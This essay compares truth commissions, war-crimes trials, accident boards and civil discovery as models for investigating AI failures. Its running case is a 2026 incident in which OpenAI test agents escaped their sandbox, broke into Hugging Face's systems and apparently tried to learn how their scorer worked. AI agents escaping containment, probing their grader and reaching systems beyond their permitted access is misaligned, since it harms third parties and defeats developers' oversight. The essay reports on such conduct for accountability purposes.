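# What formal investigations of AI failures should produce besides blame

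## What an investigation can produce, and who investigates

A formal investigation of an AI failure is an inquiry into an event in which an AI system caused harm or got past the limits its developer had set. Such investigations are new and have no settled form. Companies run some, regulators open others, and volunteers log failures in public databases. People who investigate plane crashes, war crimes and political killings have disagreed for decades about what an investigation is for. Some put a trustworthy account of the facts first. Others start from what punishment or compensation is due, or from the need to protect witnesses whose candor might prevent the next disaster.

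In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The models worked as agents, planning and acting over many steps without a person directing each one, and were supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment. They found an unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment with code packages, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside study, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which counted roughly 700 agents in the attack. They had worked at OpenAI's offices on terms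 that let the company redact non-public information.

Fortune (2026) reported that within three days of OpenAI's first post, AI executives were asking for more detail, including how the agent had rationalized its behavior. In September, Chris Painter, president of METR, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and employs two of the three outside investigators. People might also want more than facts from an investigation of the break-in.

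### Seven products

An investigation can produce findings of fact, an account of causes, recommendations, a decision on liability, redress, acknowledgement of victims, and preserved evidence.

*Findings of fact* state what happened, in what order, and who knew what at the time. Even these are in dispute. OpenAI wrote that its security team discovered the activity internally. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general wrote to the company in August that it had recognized its own role only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and went to the FBI. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI noticed something odd without understanding what it was, but the difference matters to anyone deciding whether the company was careless. The agents' purpose is also disputed. In July OpenAI described them as looking for the test answers, while Wijk and colleagues concluded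 that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

The best findings form an *authoritative record*, one that rests on tested evidence and that people with opposed interests have reason to accept. An account from the company whose agents did the damage, or from the company that suffered it, does not meet that standard on its own, even if its writers are honest.

*Causes* explain why the event happened, at several levels. One is the flaw in the package software. Another may be OpenAI's decision to let the evaluation run after it saw models escaping their test environment in late May, which the company described in a technical report covered by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers topics ranging from reward hacking, where a model games the measure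 of its success, to difficult tasks with no safe exit. METR also wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its root cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, would add the organization around the system: who approved what, which safeguards existed on paper, and how concerns were supposed to be escalated.

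*Recommendations* are proposals for preventing a repeat, addressed to someone who could act on them. OpenAI's technical report instead contains a plan of action, in which the company promises to tighten network controls for research systems, monitor the models' written reasoning and set up a centralized process for responding to incidents. An outside investigator usually cannot force a company to make such changes, but can check a year later whether it has made them.

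*Liability* is legal responsibility for harm, whether civil (compensation), regulatory (fines and orders) or criminal. The fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. *Redress* is whatever repairs a harm or makes up for it, and it does not require a court. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, sought redress without suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). His company asked for $100 million worth of computing power and the agents' full execution traces, the step-by-step logs of what they did. By 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither demand, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). The request for traces was a request for *disclosure*, which means telling investigators or the public facts that the teller could have withheld.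 All seven products of an investigation draw on disclosure.

*Acknowledgement of victims* is an official statement that particular people suffered a wrong. It is easy to overlook when the obvious victim is a company. In its July post, OpenAI thanked Hugging Face for its collaboration but did not apologize. Hugging Face did apologize to its own users for any disruption. The agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI did not name the services or the account holders. In a case involving a death or a wrongful arrest, acknowledgement would matter far more, and families might want it more than money.

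The last product is *preserved evidence*, the documents, logs and systems that later investigators will need. It is the least visible product, but nobody can reliably produce the others without it. The attorneys general listed eleven kinds of material for OpenAI to keep and warned of spoliation sanctions, which a court can impose on a party that lets evidence disappear. With AI, the evidence includes the model. METR argues that investigators need to run the models involved and reproduce what they did. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated its unreleased research model, encrypted it and closed it to researchers. This makes sense as containment, but an outsider who wanted to test the model would need OpenAI to unlock it.

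### How the products collide

An investigator who goes after one of these products can damage another, or discourage the disclosure that an investigation needs.

| Step | What it helps | What it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer admits that the team saw earlier escapes and carried on | Causes: investigators learn which warning people discounted, and why | Disclosure: a plaintiff can use the admission as proof of carelessness, so the next witness may keep quiet |
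| A state demands the names of staff who raised safety concerns | Liability: the names lead to proof that the company had warnings | Disclosure: staff may stop putting their worries in writing |
| The company and its victim settle in private | Redress: the money arrives sooner | Findings of fact: the documents may never become public |

The second row describes a real demand. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who had raised "any concern or complaint" about the safety or security of model testing, and to hand over the related documents. A prosecutor would naturally ask for this, since few people are better placed to show what managers had heard. But to comply, OpenAI has to compile a list of its internal critics. Alabama clearly knew that critics could face retaliation, because it had also signed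 the August letter demanding that OpenAI protect whistleblowers from it. Such a list might make employees less willing to speak up, though the subpoena is not evidence either way. An engineer deciding how much to volunteer would probably notice that the Alabama Attorney General (2026), in announcing the investigation, had already described a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards".

Lawmakers have two main ways to ease this conflict. A *use limit* bars a statement or report made for one purpose from being used as evidence for another, such as a lawsuit. Under a strong use limit, the engineer could talk to a safety investigator without giving the plaintiff a confession to use in court. *Conditional amnesty* goes further by protecting people from prosecution or punishment in return for something, usually full disclosure. Victims bear much of the burden of both, because a use limit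 may deprive them of evidence and an amnesty may deprive them of a conviction.

### Who investigates

What an investigation produces depends heavily on who conducts it. Seven kinds of body conduct most investigations, and they differ in who appoints them, whether they can compel evidence, and what they may decide.

A *truth commission* is a temporary official body that investigates a pattern of past abuses and issues findings and recommendations, but cannot convict anyone. A president, a parliament or the parties to a peace agreement usually create it. Some commissions can compel evidence. South Africa's could summon witnesses, for example, but Chile's 1990 commission could not. A *tribunal* is a court that decides whether named defendants are guilty or liable. Its judges can order people to produce evidence and can sentence those they convict. Governments set up most tribunals and choose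 the judges, though the UN Security Council created those for Yugoslavia and Rwanda.

An investigation of a software company is most like a truth commission or war-crimes tribunal in that the people who know most about what happened often have the most to lose by talking. The analogy fails on the gravity of the wrongs, since those commissions and tribunals dealt with murder and torture. It also fails on intent, because the worst political crimes were policy, while an AI failure may be something that nobody wanted.

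The *accident investigator* is a closer parallel. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board is a permanent agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board can subpoena evidence, but it conducts *no-blame investigations*, which aim only to prevent recurrence and do not decide fault or liability. It names probable causes and makes recommendations.

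Governments also appoint a *public inquiry* to investigate a single event or scandal, often chaired by a judge. Under Britain's Inquiries Act of 2005, the chair can require people to testify and hand over documents, and may criticize people by name, but cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability.

A *regulator* is a permanent authority that enforces a particular body of law. The government appoints its head, though voters elect most American state attorneys general. A regulator can usually demand documents. Alabama did so under its deceptive-trade law, and California's attorney general has since done the same, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Depending on the statute, a regulator may also fine a company, order changes or take it to court.

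In a *civil court*, judges appointed by the state or elected by voters hear claims for compensation or for an order that the defendant stop doing something. The court can compel evidence through *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over documents, data and testimony, and it decides who is liable and for how much. The public may see little of this material, because a judge can keep it confidential with a *protective order*. *Legal privilege*, the right to withhold communications with lawyers and some work done at their direction, also limits what courts and regulators can obtain. Alabama told OpenAI to list every document it withheld on such grounds, with the author, the recipients and the reason, and to keep the originals intact.

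The *incident database* has the least power of the seven, because the nonprofits and international organizations that run these databases do so on their own initiative and cannot compel anything. Their editors gather news stories, and sometimes public submissions, and decide only whether an event fits their definition. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Sidhu and colleagues found that definitions differ on whether to include a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

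### How sure an investigator has to be

A standard of proof is how certain a body must be before it may state something as established. Criminal courts use the highest standard, proof *beyond reasonable doubt*. If the evidence leaves a sensible doubt about guilt, the court must acquit, even when it thinks the defendant probably did it. Civil courts generally use the *balance of probabilities*, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. The claimant must show that a fact is more likely true than false.

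An explanation is not proven just because it is the best one available. In 1976 the cargo ship *Popi M* sank in calm Mediterranean water, and its owners blamed a submarine when they claimed on their insurance. The trial judge thought a submarine very unlikely but accepted the theory because the insurers' explanation, wear and tear, seemed even less likely. In 1985 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned the decision, ruling that a judge who finds every theory improbable should hold that the claimant has not proved the case.

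Accident investigators have no such burden, because no party wins or loses in their investigations. Their *probable cause* is the cause or set of causes that best explains the accident, given the evidence. (In American criminal law, the term means the grounds police need for an arrest or a search.) With the *Popi M* on the seabed, an investigator could have left the cause undetermined and still recommended better hull inspections.

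Public inquiries and truth commissions have more freedom to choose a standard of proof, and some state how certain they are of each finding. Sir Robert Owen, who chaired Britain's inquiry into the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko, reported in 2016 that he was sure two named men had carried it out and that President Putin had probably approved the operation, a finding too uncertain for a criminal conviction. Incident databases require much less proof. The AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections, defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm, so an entry can be accurate even if the allegation is wrong.

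OpenAI's decision to carry on after the escapes in May would be judged differently under each standard. A prosecutor bringing a hacking charge would generally have to prove that someone meant to enter a computer without permission, and neither OpenAI nor its outside investigators reported that anyone told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A civil claimant would have to show only that, more likely than not, carrying on was careless and led to the loss. An accident investigator could name the decision as a probable cause without deciding whether it was careless.

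Choosing who investigates an AI failure therefore partly means choosing whether to prioritize an authoritative record, a decision on liability, or protection for people who disclose information. Where an investigation cannot have all three, the choice also involves deciding how much of one to give up for another.

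## The case for putting the factual record first: truth commissions

The case for putting an authoritative record ahead of punishment comes largely from countries where soldiers and police killed people in secret and the government then denied it. Argentina set up its truth commission in 1983 and Chile in 1990, and the two sides in Guatemala's civil war agreed on one in 1994. In all three countries the armed forces kept enough power to limit what the courts could do, so the commissions were partly a substitute for full justice, though their defenders think commissions also have merits of their own.

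José Zalaquett, a lawyer who sat on Chile's truth commission, made the case for establishing the facts first in *Truth Commissions* (1997), an edited roundtable transcript from the Harvard Law School Human Rights Program. He argued that a society has to rebuild its moral foundations after crimes by the state, and that a commission helps most where large parts of the public do not believe the facts or will not admit them. Four of Chile's eight commissioners had supported General Augusto Pinochet's military government. When they joined the other four in reporting that the state had murdered prisoners, Pinochet's admirers could not easily dismiss the finding as enemy propaganda. Zalaquett thought a few exemplary trials could also be useful, but not as a replacement for the full account.

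The writer Michael Ignatieff made a more modest claim for commissions. *The Many Faces of Truth*, an essay from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, quotes him as saying that such truth-telling "narrows the space of acceptable lies". People can still argue about whether a coup was necessary, but it is no longer acceptable to claim that the disappeared ran off to live abroad.

Zalaquett also wanted official acknowledgement of the facts. A mother may know that soldiers took her son and still need the state to admit it. The political theorist André du Toit told the Harvard roundtable that many people who testified in public in South Africa had little new information to give. They came to tell their own stories to an official body that would listen.

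Priscilla Hayner, who interviewed survivors in several countries for *Unspeakable Truths*, wrote that "forgetting may be impossible". Some survivors told her that they could start to recover only once they had learned every detail, including who was responsible. Others wanted to leave the past alone. One Salvadoran man told her that he would lose a day's work by going to the commission and that it would change nothing.

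The legal scholar Martha Minow, in *Between Vengeance and Forgiveness* (1998), argued that a commission may serve as well as prosecution, or better, if the aims include restoring victims' dignity and reconciling a divided country. A trial centers on the defendant, whose lawyer may cross-examine the victim. But Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at the Harvard roundtable, pointed out that many victims ask a commission for justice, and that a commission that offers them therapy instead may be using them as a means to national healing.

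### From mandate to testimony

A commission's *mandate* is the law, decree or agreement that sets out what it may investigate and with what powers. The people who negotiate it may have a great deal to hide. *Guatemala*, a case study by the International Center for Transitional Justice (ICTJ), recounts that the country's government and guerrillas wrote their commission's mandate without consulting the public. They gave the commission no subpoena power and at most a year to work. They also barred it from holding any individual responsible and its report from having any judicial effect.

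The ban on blaming individuals did the drafters little good, because the commissioners concentrated on institutions instead and ended up accusing the state of genocide. The commissioners also got extensions, and foreign donors covered more than 90 percent of the $9.8 million cost. The lack of subpoena power did more damage. In 2005, six years after the commission reported, human-rights officials came across a building with some 80 million pages of national police records, an archive the government had told the commission did not exist.

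Argentina's commission, CONADEP, had a narrower subject. President Raúl Alfonsín created it to find out what had happened to the disappeared, the people security forces had abducted during the 1976–1983 dictatorship and denied holding. The novelist Ernesto Sábato chaired it.

The next step is *statement-taking*. Argentine human-rights groups gave CONADEP the files they had built up under the dictatorship, according to Memoria Abierta, an Argentine memory organization. CONADEP's staff also traveled the country to hear relatives, survivors and some members of the security forces, and by September 1984 the commission had 7,380 files. Guatemala's commission had 14 offices, and its staff visited more than 2,000 villages. ICTJ counts more than 7,000 interviews there, while the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) counts more than 11,000.

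One interview may describe a raid in which thirty people died, some of whom the witness can name. *Coding* turns that story into records that a computer can sort. Staff enter each victim and each act separately, with the date, the place and the force responsible. They use a fixed vocabulary so that two coders classify the same act the same way. Plotting killings by date and military unit let analysts in El Salvador compare the deaths with a list of commanders, which a witness to one raid could not have done.

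*Corroboration* means checking testimony against other evidence. CONADEP's staff went to the places where survivors said the security forces had held them, and identified about 340 secret detention centers. Some commissions then hold *hearings*. Guatemala's commission took evidence in confidence to protect witnesses, while South Africa's let the public watch. Du Toit thought open hearings were harder to control than a final report, because a report's drafters can leave things out. But open hearings can also miss things. Most of the women who testified in South Africa spoke about husbands and sons, and hardly any had yet described what had happened to themselves. The journalist Tina Rosenberg suggested that many women would not want to talk about rape in public.

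### Single cases and patterns

A commission that hears thousands of people cannot investigate each story as a court would. Chapman and Ball (2001), in *The Truth of Truth Commissions*, distinguished between "micro-truth", which concerns particular events and people, and "macro-truth", which concerns the contexts, causes and patterns of abuse. They thought commissions were much better at establishing macro-truth.

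Zalaquett said that Chile's commission could account for every death, but could not decide which of tens of thousands of possible claimants had been tortured, because most had no witnesses and no visible marks years later. The commission therefore described the scale, methods and effects of torture as a practice. This was a strong finding about the Chilean state, but it offered fairly little to a survivor who wanted the commission to confirm his own case.

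Guatemala's report has the same strength. The commission recorded 42,275 victims and verified 626 mass killings, according to *Truth or Reconciliation Mechanism*, a summary by the Peace Accords Matrix, a project that tracks peace agreements. About 83 percent of the victims were Mayan. The state was responsible for 93 percent of the violations, and 91 percent took place between 1978 and 1984. The commissioners concluded that the army's attacks on Mayan groups between 1981 and 1983 included "acts of genocide", a conclusion they could hardly have reached from one massacre.

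However, these percentages describe only the people who appear in the records. CONADEP documented 8,960 disappearances but put the true number between 10,000 and 30,000 because many families were afraid to come forward, according to *Truth Commission*, a summary by the United States Institute of Peace. If the army's victims were more or less willing to testify than the guerrillas' victims, the army's recorded share of the blame would also be wrong.

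### Counting deaths that nobody reported

During El Salvador's civil war, the regime's apologists claimed that no more than 20,000 people had died, while some activists claimed 100,000 or more. Hoover Green and Ball (2019), in *Civilian killings and disappearances during civil war in El Salvador (1980‒1992)*, later estimated the toll by matching four lists of victims. The method, *capture–recapture*, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, tags them, releases them and counts how many of the next catch have tags.

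Suppose a church has a list of 600 victims, a human-rights group has a list of 400, and 120 people are on both. The church therefore found 120 of the group's 400, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all victims, the total is 600 / 0.3, or 2,000. The general formula for the estimated total is *N* = *A* × *B* / *M*, where *A* and *B* are the lengths of the lists and *M* is the number of people on both. The two lists contain 880 different people, so an estimated 1,120 victims are on neither.

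This works only if the lists are *independent*, meaning that being on one makes a victim no more or less likely to be on the other. If the same priest sent families to both organizations, the overlap might be 240, and the formula would give 1,000. If the organizations served hostile communities, the overlap might be 60, and the formula would give 4,000.

Even organizations that never speak to each other can produce dependent lists. Imagine that 1,000 victims died near roads and 1,000 in remote villages, and that each organization finds 60 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. Each list then has 700 names, with about 370 in common, and the formula gives roughly 1,324 deaths instead of 2,000. Jewell, Spagat and Jewell explain in *Capture-Recapture Estimation of War Deaths* that the counts from two lists alone are not enough to test for independence. More lists allow a weaker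 assumption, but part of it always remains untestable.

For Guatemala, the statistician Patrick Ball had three lists: the commission's own, one from the Catholic Church and one from CIIDH, a human-rights research center. In *The Guatemalan Commission for Historical Clarification*, Ball (2000) describes how analysts compared random samples by hand because witnesses and translators had spelled Mayan names differently. The lists held 54,643 killings, or an estimated 47,803 after Ball allowed for duplicates. With a three-list version of the formula, he estimated that about 132,000 people had died, with a range of 119,300 to 145,000. That would leave about 84,000 killings that none of the projects recorded, according to HRDAG's *Guatemala 1993-1999*.

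Applying the simple two-list formula to Ball's national figures for 1978 to 1996 shows how much depends on the choice of lists:

| Lists | Killings on each | Estimated overlap | Two-list estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Commission and Church | 24,505 and 21,060 | 4,336 | 119,000 |
| Commission and CIIDH | 24,505 and 8,500 | 1,291 | 161,000 |
| Church and CIIDH | 21,060 and 8,500 | 1,027 | 174,000 |

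Independent lists with even coverage should give similar estimates, but these do not. Their coverage was uneven. In northern Huehuetenango, the commission recorded 1,746 killings and CIIDH recorded one. Ball reduced the problem by drawing his regions to separate areas with such differences, but the estimates still depend on the choice of model. Peru's commission used the same family of methods, and *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts’ Casualties* (2012) disputes how its consultants handled the many killings that only one source had documented.

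Jewell and colleagues recommend starting with every two-list estimate and discussing how the lists might depend on each other. They also think a credible minimum is sometimes more useful than a shaky central estimate. In Guatemala, the 47,803 reported killings alone would have been enough to refute the claim that the massacres were isolated excesses.

### What a trial would leave out

A criminal court asks whether a defendant broke a law in force at the time, while a commission can ask how the institution worked. Zalaquett said that a list of 3,000 cases would be "utterly meaningless" without an account of the secret police, its structure and methods. ICTJ notes that Guatemala's commission went further back, to historical injustices and weak national institutions.

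But the historian Charles Maier, also at the Harvard roundtable, thought commissions had not been very successful at explaining organization and responsibility. Part of the difficulty is getting insiders to talk. Manouri Muttetuwegama, who sat on a Sri Lankan commission on disappearances, said that civilians could identify only their local police sergeant or army private. The chain of command became visible when people inside it talked, and South Africa offered amnesty to give such people a reason to talk.

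A commission can also examine harm that was legal. Rosenberg observed that in communist Eastern Europe the state could lawfully tap telephones, and ordinary people kept the system running without thinking of themselves as perpetrators. A German parliamentary commission collected 759 academic papers on how East Germany had worked. No prosecutor could have brought a case against the teachers and neighbors who went along with the system. But a commission's mandate can exclude such harm. South Africa's commission concentrated on gross violations such as murder and torture, and du Toit complained that it was sidelining apartheid itself, a system of laws in which, he said, "all of us were implicated".

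Widening an inquiry to include causes invites disagreement. Zalaquett wanted commissions to stay close to the facts because historians and political opponents will always disagree about causes, and Chile's commissioners deliberately took no position on whether the 1973 coup was justified. Argentina's experience supports his view. Crenzel (2024) recounts in *La historia política del Nunca Más* that in 2006 the government added a new prologue to CONADEP's report, challenging the original prologue's interpretation of the violence. Former commissioners were still protesting when a new edition appeared in 2012. But an investigator who leaves out causes to avoid a dispute may have little to offer people who want to prevent a repeat. It seems reasonable to describe how the institution operated and leave the longer history to others.

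### Whether to name names

Commissions disagree most sharply about whether to publish the names of people they believe responsible. El Salvador's commission named more than forty in 1993, partly because its members did not trust the country's courts to act. Parliament passed a general amnesty within a week, so for many of those people the report was the only official accountability they were likely to face. According to a National Academies chapter on truth commissions, the few commissions that name perpetrators do so partly to create some public and moral accountability.

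Zalaquett thought that naming perpetrators in a commission's report violated the rule of law. He said a commission that assigns individual blame turns from an ethical body into a "kangaroo court". The person it names has had no trial and may have had no chance to question the witnesses, yet most readers will take an official finding as a conviction. Chile's commission instead sent its evidence about perpetrators to the courts under seal. That protects the accused, but it leaves victims dependent on courts that may do nothing, and Chile's 1978 amnesty blocked most prosecutions for crimes committed in the first five years of military rule.

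A commission can more easily defend naming a person if it has warned them, heard their reply and stated how sure it is. A commission without subpoena power will struggle to meet those conditions, because it may be unable to obtain documents that might clear or incriminate the person.

### The report and the archive

Governments can ignore a report. Muttetuwegama feared that hers would sit in a file for thirty years until a researcher found it. In Guatemala, the commissioners presented theirs to a packed National Theater in February 1999, but Hernández Pico (1999) reported at the time, in *Memory of Silence*, that the government's first response showed how hard the country would find it to face its past. Officials did not follow the recommendations very diligently.

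Victims and survivors in Guatemala have relied on the report in trials, reparation claims and searches for the disappeared, according to the human-rights organization Impunity Watch (2020). Guatemala set up a reparations program in 2003. Ten years later a court convicted the former dictator Efraín Ríos Montt of genocide, but the Constitutional Court annulled the verdict within two weeks. Argentina's military juntas went to trial much sooner, in 1985. CONADEP's report, *Nunca Más* ("Never Again"), became a bestseller, and the court accepted it as key evidence, according to *Memory of the Argentina Disappearances*.

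A report is a summary, so anyone who wants to check it needs the archive of statements and documents behind it. Guatemala's commission promised its witnesses secrecy, and its files are sealed for decades at the United Nations in New York. Without that promise, frightened villagers might not have talked. But the secrecy also prevents historians and prosecutors from checking the commission's work, and relatives from reading what a neighbor may have told it.

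### A pattern across many deployments

Chapman and Ball were writing about political violence, so their distinction applies to AI only by analogy. A micro-truth inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in would establish what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 and who had ignored which warning. A macro-truth inquiry would cover every developer and establish how often agents had escaped their test environments, what kind of training they had received, and what staff usually did when they noticed. It might also examine a hiring model that hundreds of employers use and that rejects older applicants slightly too often. No single applicant could detect this, and each employer might see only a few cases and not knowingly break any law.

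Witnesses to AI failures, like those who testify to truth commissions, are scattered, and each knows a small part. Capture–recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between lists, would be harder to apply. An investigator could compare news reports with an incident database, but the database's editors get many of their cases from the news, so the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. An applicant who never learns that a model rejected her will not be on any list. Jewell and colleagues write that "no statistical cleverness" can uncover deaths that no list could capture. An investigator might find unreported AI failures in developers' logs, and with full access could count many of them directly instead of estimating.

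The comparison with a country after a dictatorship is weakest when it comes to getting that access. The Israeli political theorist Yael Tamir told the Harvard roundtable that truth commissions usually become feasible after a sharp break, when new rulers can openly reject what their predecessors did. An AI company under investigation normally still has the same managers and lawyers, and a product to sell. Chile is a closer match than Argentina because Pinochet still commanded the army while the commission worked.

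Zalaquett's confidence that the facts would "speak for themselves" also depended on the kind of facts he had. Once people accept that the state tortured prisoners, they do not need to discuss how much torture would have been acceptable. But if an investigator established that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 50,000 conversations, patients, critics and the company could all accept that figure and still disagree about whether anyone should use the chatbot.

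## The case for putting liability first: trials and court-ordered disclosure

If one of those dangerous answers killed a patient, the family could sue, and a court would have to decide whether the company should have been selling the chatbot in that condition. People who put liability first value this duty to decide. They also think courts can get facts that an investigator who can only ask for them never would. Guatemala's government told the country's truth commission that it had no police archive, and the commission had to accept that answer. An American judge can fine a party that withholds documents or, in serious cases, tell the jury to assume that the missing documents were unfavorable to that party.

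In court, the other side can then challenge the evidence. A lawyer can ask a manager under oath whether anyone warned him, and then produce an email containing a warning. Trials also assign responsibility to particular people. The Nuremberg judges wrote that crimes against international law are committed "by men, not by abstract entities", and Antonio Cassese, the Yugoslavia tribunal's first president, argued that convicting individuals keeps a whole people from bearing the blame. Court judgments can also be enforced. Creditors can seize the assets of a company that ignores a judgment, whereas officials in Guatemala could ignore the commission's recommendations.

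A lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in could require OpenAI's managers to testify under oath about the escapes in May. The outside investigators who worked at the company's offices could not require sworn testimony.

### Whether a trial should write history

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt thought a court should decide only the case in front of it. She reported on the 1961 trial in Jerusalem of Adolf Eichmann, who had organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps. The prosecutor, Gideon Hausner, wanted the trial to tell the story of the whole Holocaust, and he called about a hundred survivors, many from places where Eichmann had played little part. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), Arendt wrote that the purpose of a trial is "to render justice, and nothing else". She thought anything more distracted the court from what Eichmann had done. The Israeli judges partly shared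 this view, and warned in their judgment against straying into questions that belonged to historians.

In *The Memory of Judgment* (2001), the legal scholar Lawrence Douglas argued that the trials of Nazis and their collaborators could teach the public as well as judge the accused, and that survivors' testimony in Jerusalem had conveyed something that the documents used at Nuremberg had not. But he also showed how legal categories could distort the history. At Nuremberg, prosecutors screened a film of the liberated concentration camps as part of a case centered on aggressive war, and the film's narrator barely mentioned Jews.

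The anthropologist Richard Ashby Wilson interviewed prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges for *Writing History in International Criminal Trials* (2011). He found that courts often write a good deal of history for legal reasons. A prosecutor who alleges genocide has to prove that the accused intended to destroy a group, which is hard to do without explaining where the plan came from. The Yugoslavia tribunal's first full judgment, against the Bosnian Serb Duško Tadić, therefore opens with a long account of how the country fell apart. Wilson also found that each side used its own expert historians to advance its case, and that judges sometimes gave those experts little weight.

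Wilson's evidence suggests that Arendt's line is hard to maintain in practice, because how much history a court needs depends on the charge. In lawsuits over AI, it likewise depends on the claim. To win under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to show that the product was defective, and what managers knew may hardly matter. A plaintiff who wants punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, usually has to show what the company knew and when, and so will look for internal warnings going back years.

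### What the charges left out

Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, built his case mainly on captured German documents. Defendants found it harder to disown their own signatures than to accuse a witness of lying. "We must establish incredible events by credible evidence," Jackson had told President Truman. The main trial ended in 1946 with 19 convictions and three acquittals. Historians still use its published record, which contains 42 volumes of testimony, orders, minutes and reports.

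The charges shaped what that record left out. The tribunal's charter covered persecution only if it was connected to the war, so most of what the Nazis did to German Jews before 1939 fell outside the judgment. Soviet prosecutors accused the Germans of murdering thousands of Polish officers at Katyn, a crime the Soviet secret police had committed. The judges left Katyn out of the judgment without explanation. The investigators were also in a hurry, and they did not find the minutes of the Wannsee conference, where officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, until 1947, after the main trial was over.

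Plea bargains caused a different problem at the Yugoslavia tribunal (the ICTY), where two cases showed that bargained confessions need checking like any other evidence. Biljana Plavšić, a former president of the Bosnian Serb republic, pleaded guilty to persecution in 2002, and prosecutors dropped the other charges, including genocide. Her plea spared victims from testifying and was a rare admission from a leader. But in a 2009 interview she said she had done nothing wrong and had pleaded guilty to get rid of the other charges. The intelligence officer Momir Nikolić gave prosecutors valuable inside testimony about the Srebrenica massacre as part of his plea, but later admitted that, to secure the deal, he had falsely confessed to ordering some of the executions.

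A trial can also end without a verdict because the defendant dies. Slobodan Milošević, the former president of Serbia, had been on trial for four years when he died in his cell in March 2006, and the tribunal closed the case. It kept the transcripts and exhibits, so historians have the evidence, but no judge said which parts of it were proven. The government in Belgrade had handed over minutes of its wartime defense council, which were among the most important documents, on condition that the tribunal keep parts of them secret. When Bosnia sued Serbia for genocide in another court, that court declined to order Serbia to produce the full version.

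### Judging machines from the outside

Judges at the ICTY also had to rule on technology they did not understand and sometimes could not examine. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys around Srebrenica, and later dug up many of the bodies and moved them to hide the crime. Survivors could describe the executions they had escaped, but could not say how many people had died or where the bodies had been taken.

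In the trial of General Radislav Krstić, the prosecution combined survivors' accounts with shell casings, traces of explosives and tissue, the contents of mass graves and aerial photographs. The judges checked the forensic evidence against the survivors' accounts, rather than treating it as proof on its own, and found that the two matched. In a later case against Vujadin Popović and others, the defense called its own experts to challenge the DNA matching used to identify victims and the qualifications of the scientists who did it. The judges could not have run a DNA test themselves, but they could watch one set of experts try to discredit the other's work, and they concluded that the challenge had only made the DNA evidence look more reliable.

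The satellite and aerial images were harder to test. The United States supplied them on condition that nobody discuss in court how it had made them, and the defense in the case of Zdravko Tolimir objected that it could not verify them. The judges admitted the images largely because they trusted the source, much as a court accepts a certified document. This was tolerable because investigators could check the images by digging where the earth looked disturbed, and they found bodies there.

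Scholars have concluded from this that a court can hold people accountable without a full explanation of how an AI system works inside. The court can check the system's output against independent evidence, let opposing experts challenge it, and establish where the data came from and who has altered it since. In the Hugging Face case, an expert could compare OpenAI's logs with Hugging Face's server records.

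The analogy is weaker on whether the evidence can be trusted. The United States was not a defendant at the ICTY, but in most AI cases the company being sued would supply the logs. A laboratory can also repeat a DNA test and expect the same result, while a model may act differently the second time, and the developer may have changed it in between. Outside checks are better at establishing what a model did than why it did it.

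### How discovery works

Discovery in an American civil case lets private people demand evidence from their opponent, while a war-crimes prosecutor often has to rely on governments' cooperation to get it.

A company's *duty to preserve* evidence begins when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, often before one is filed. It must then suspend routine deletion and tell its staff to keep anything that may be relevant. If a federal judge finds that a party destroyed electronic data to keep it from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the data was unfavorable to that party. The remedies are milder if the party was only careless.

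Each side can then request documents, written answers and access to equipment, as long as the requests are relevant and proportionate to the case. It can also ask the opponent to admit specific facts. In a case described below, Tesla (2025) acknowledged in a court filing that it had admitted knowing of eight other crashes involving inattentive drivers and its automatic steering.

In a *deposition*, lawyers question a witness under oath before the trial, and the answers are transcribed. Lawyers can depose people outside the company they are suing. In a copyright suit by authors against OpenAI, a judge ordered the chief executive of its rival Anthropic, a former OpenAI employee, to give a deposition, according to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*.

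If the other side disputes a claim of legal privilege, the judge may read the documents in private. Privilege does not cover communications that a client used to further a crime or fraud.

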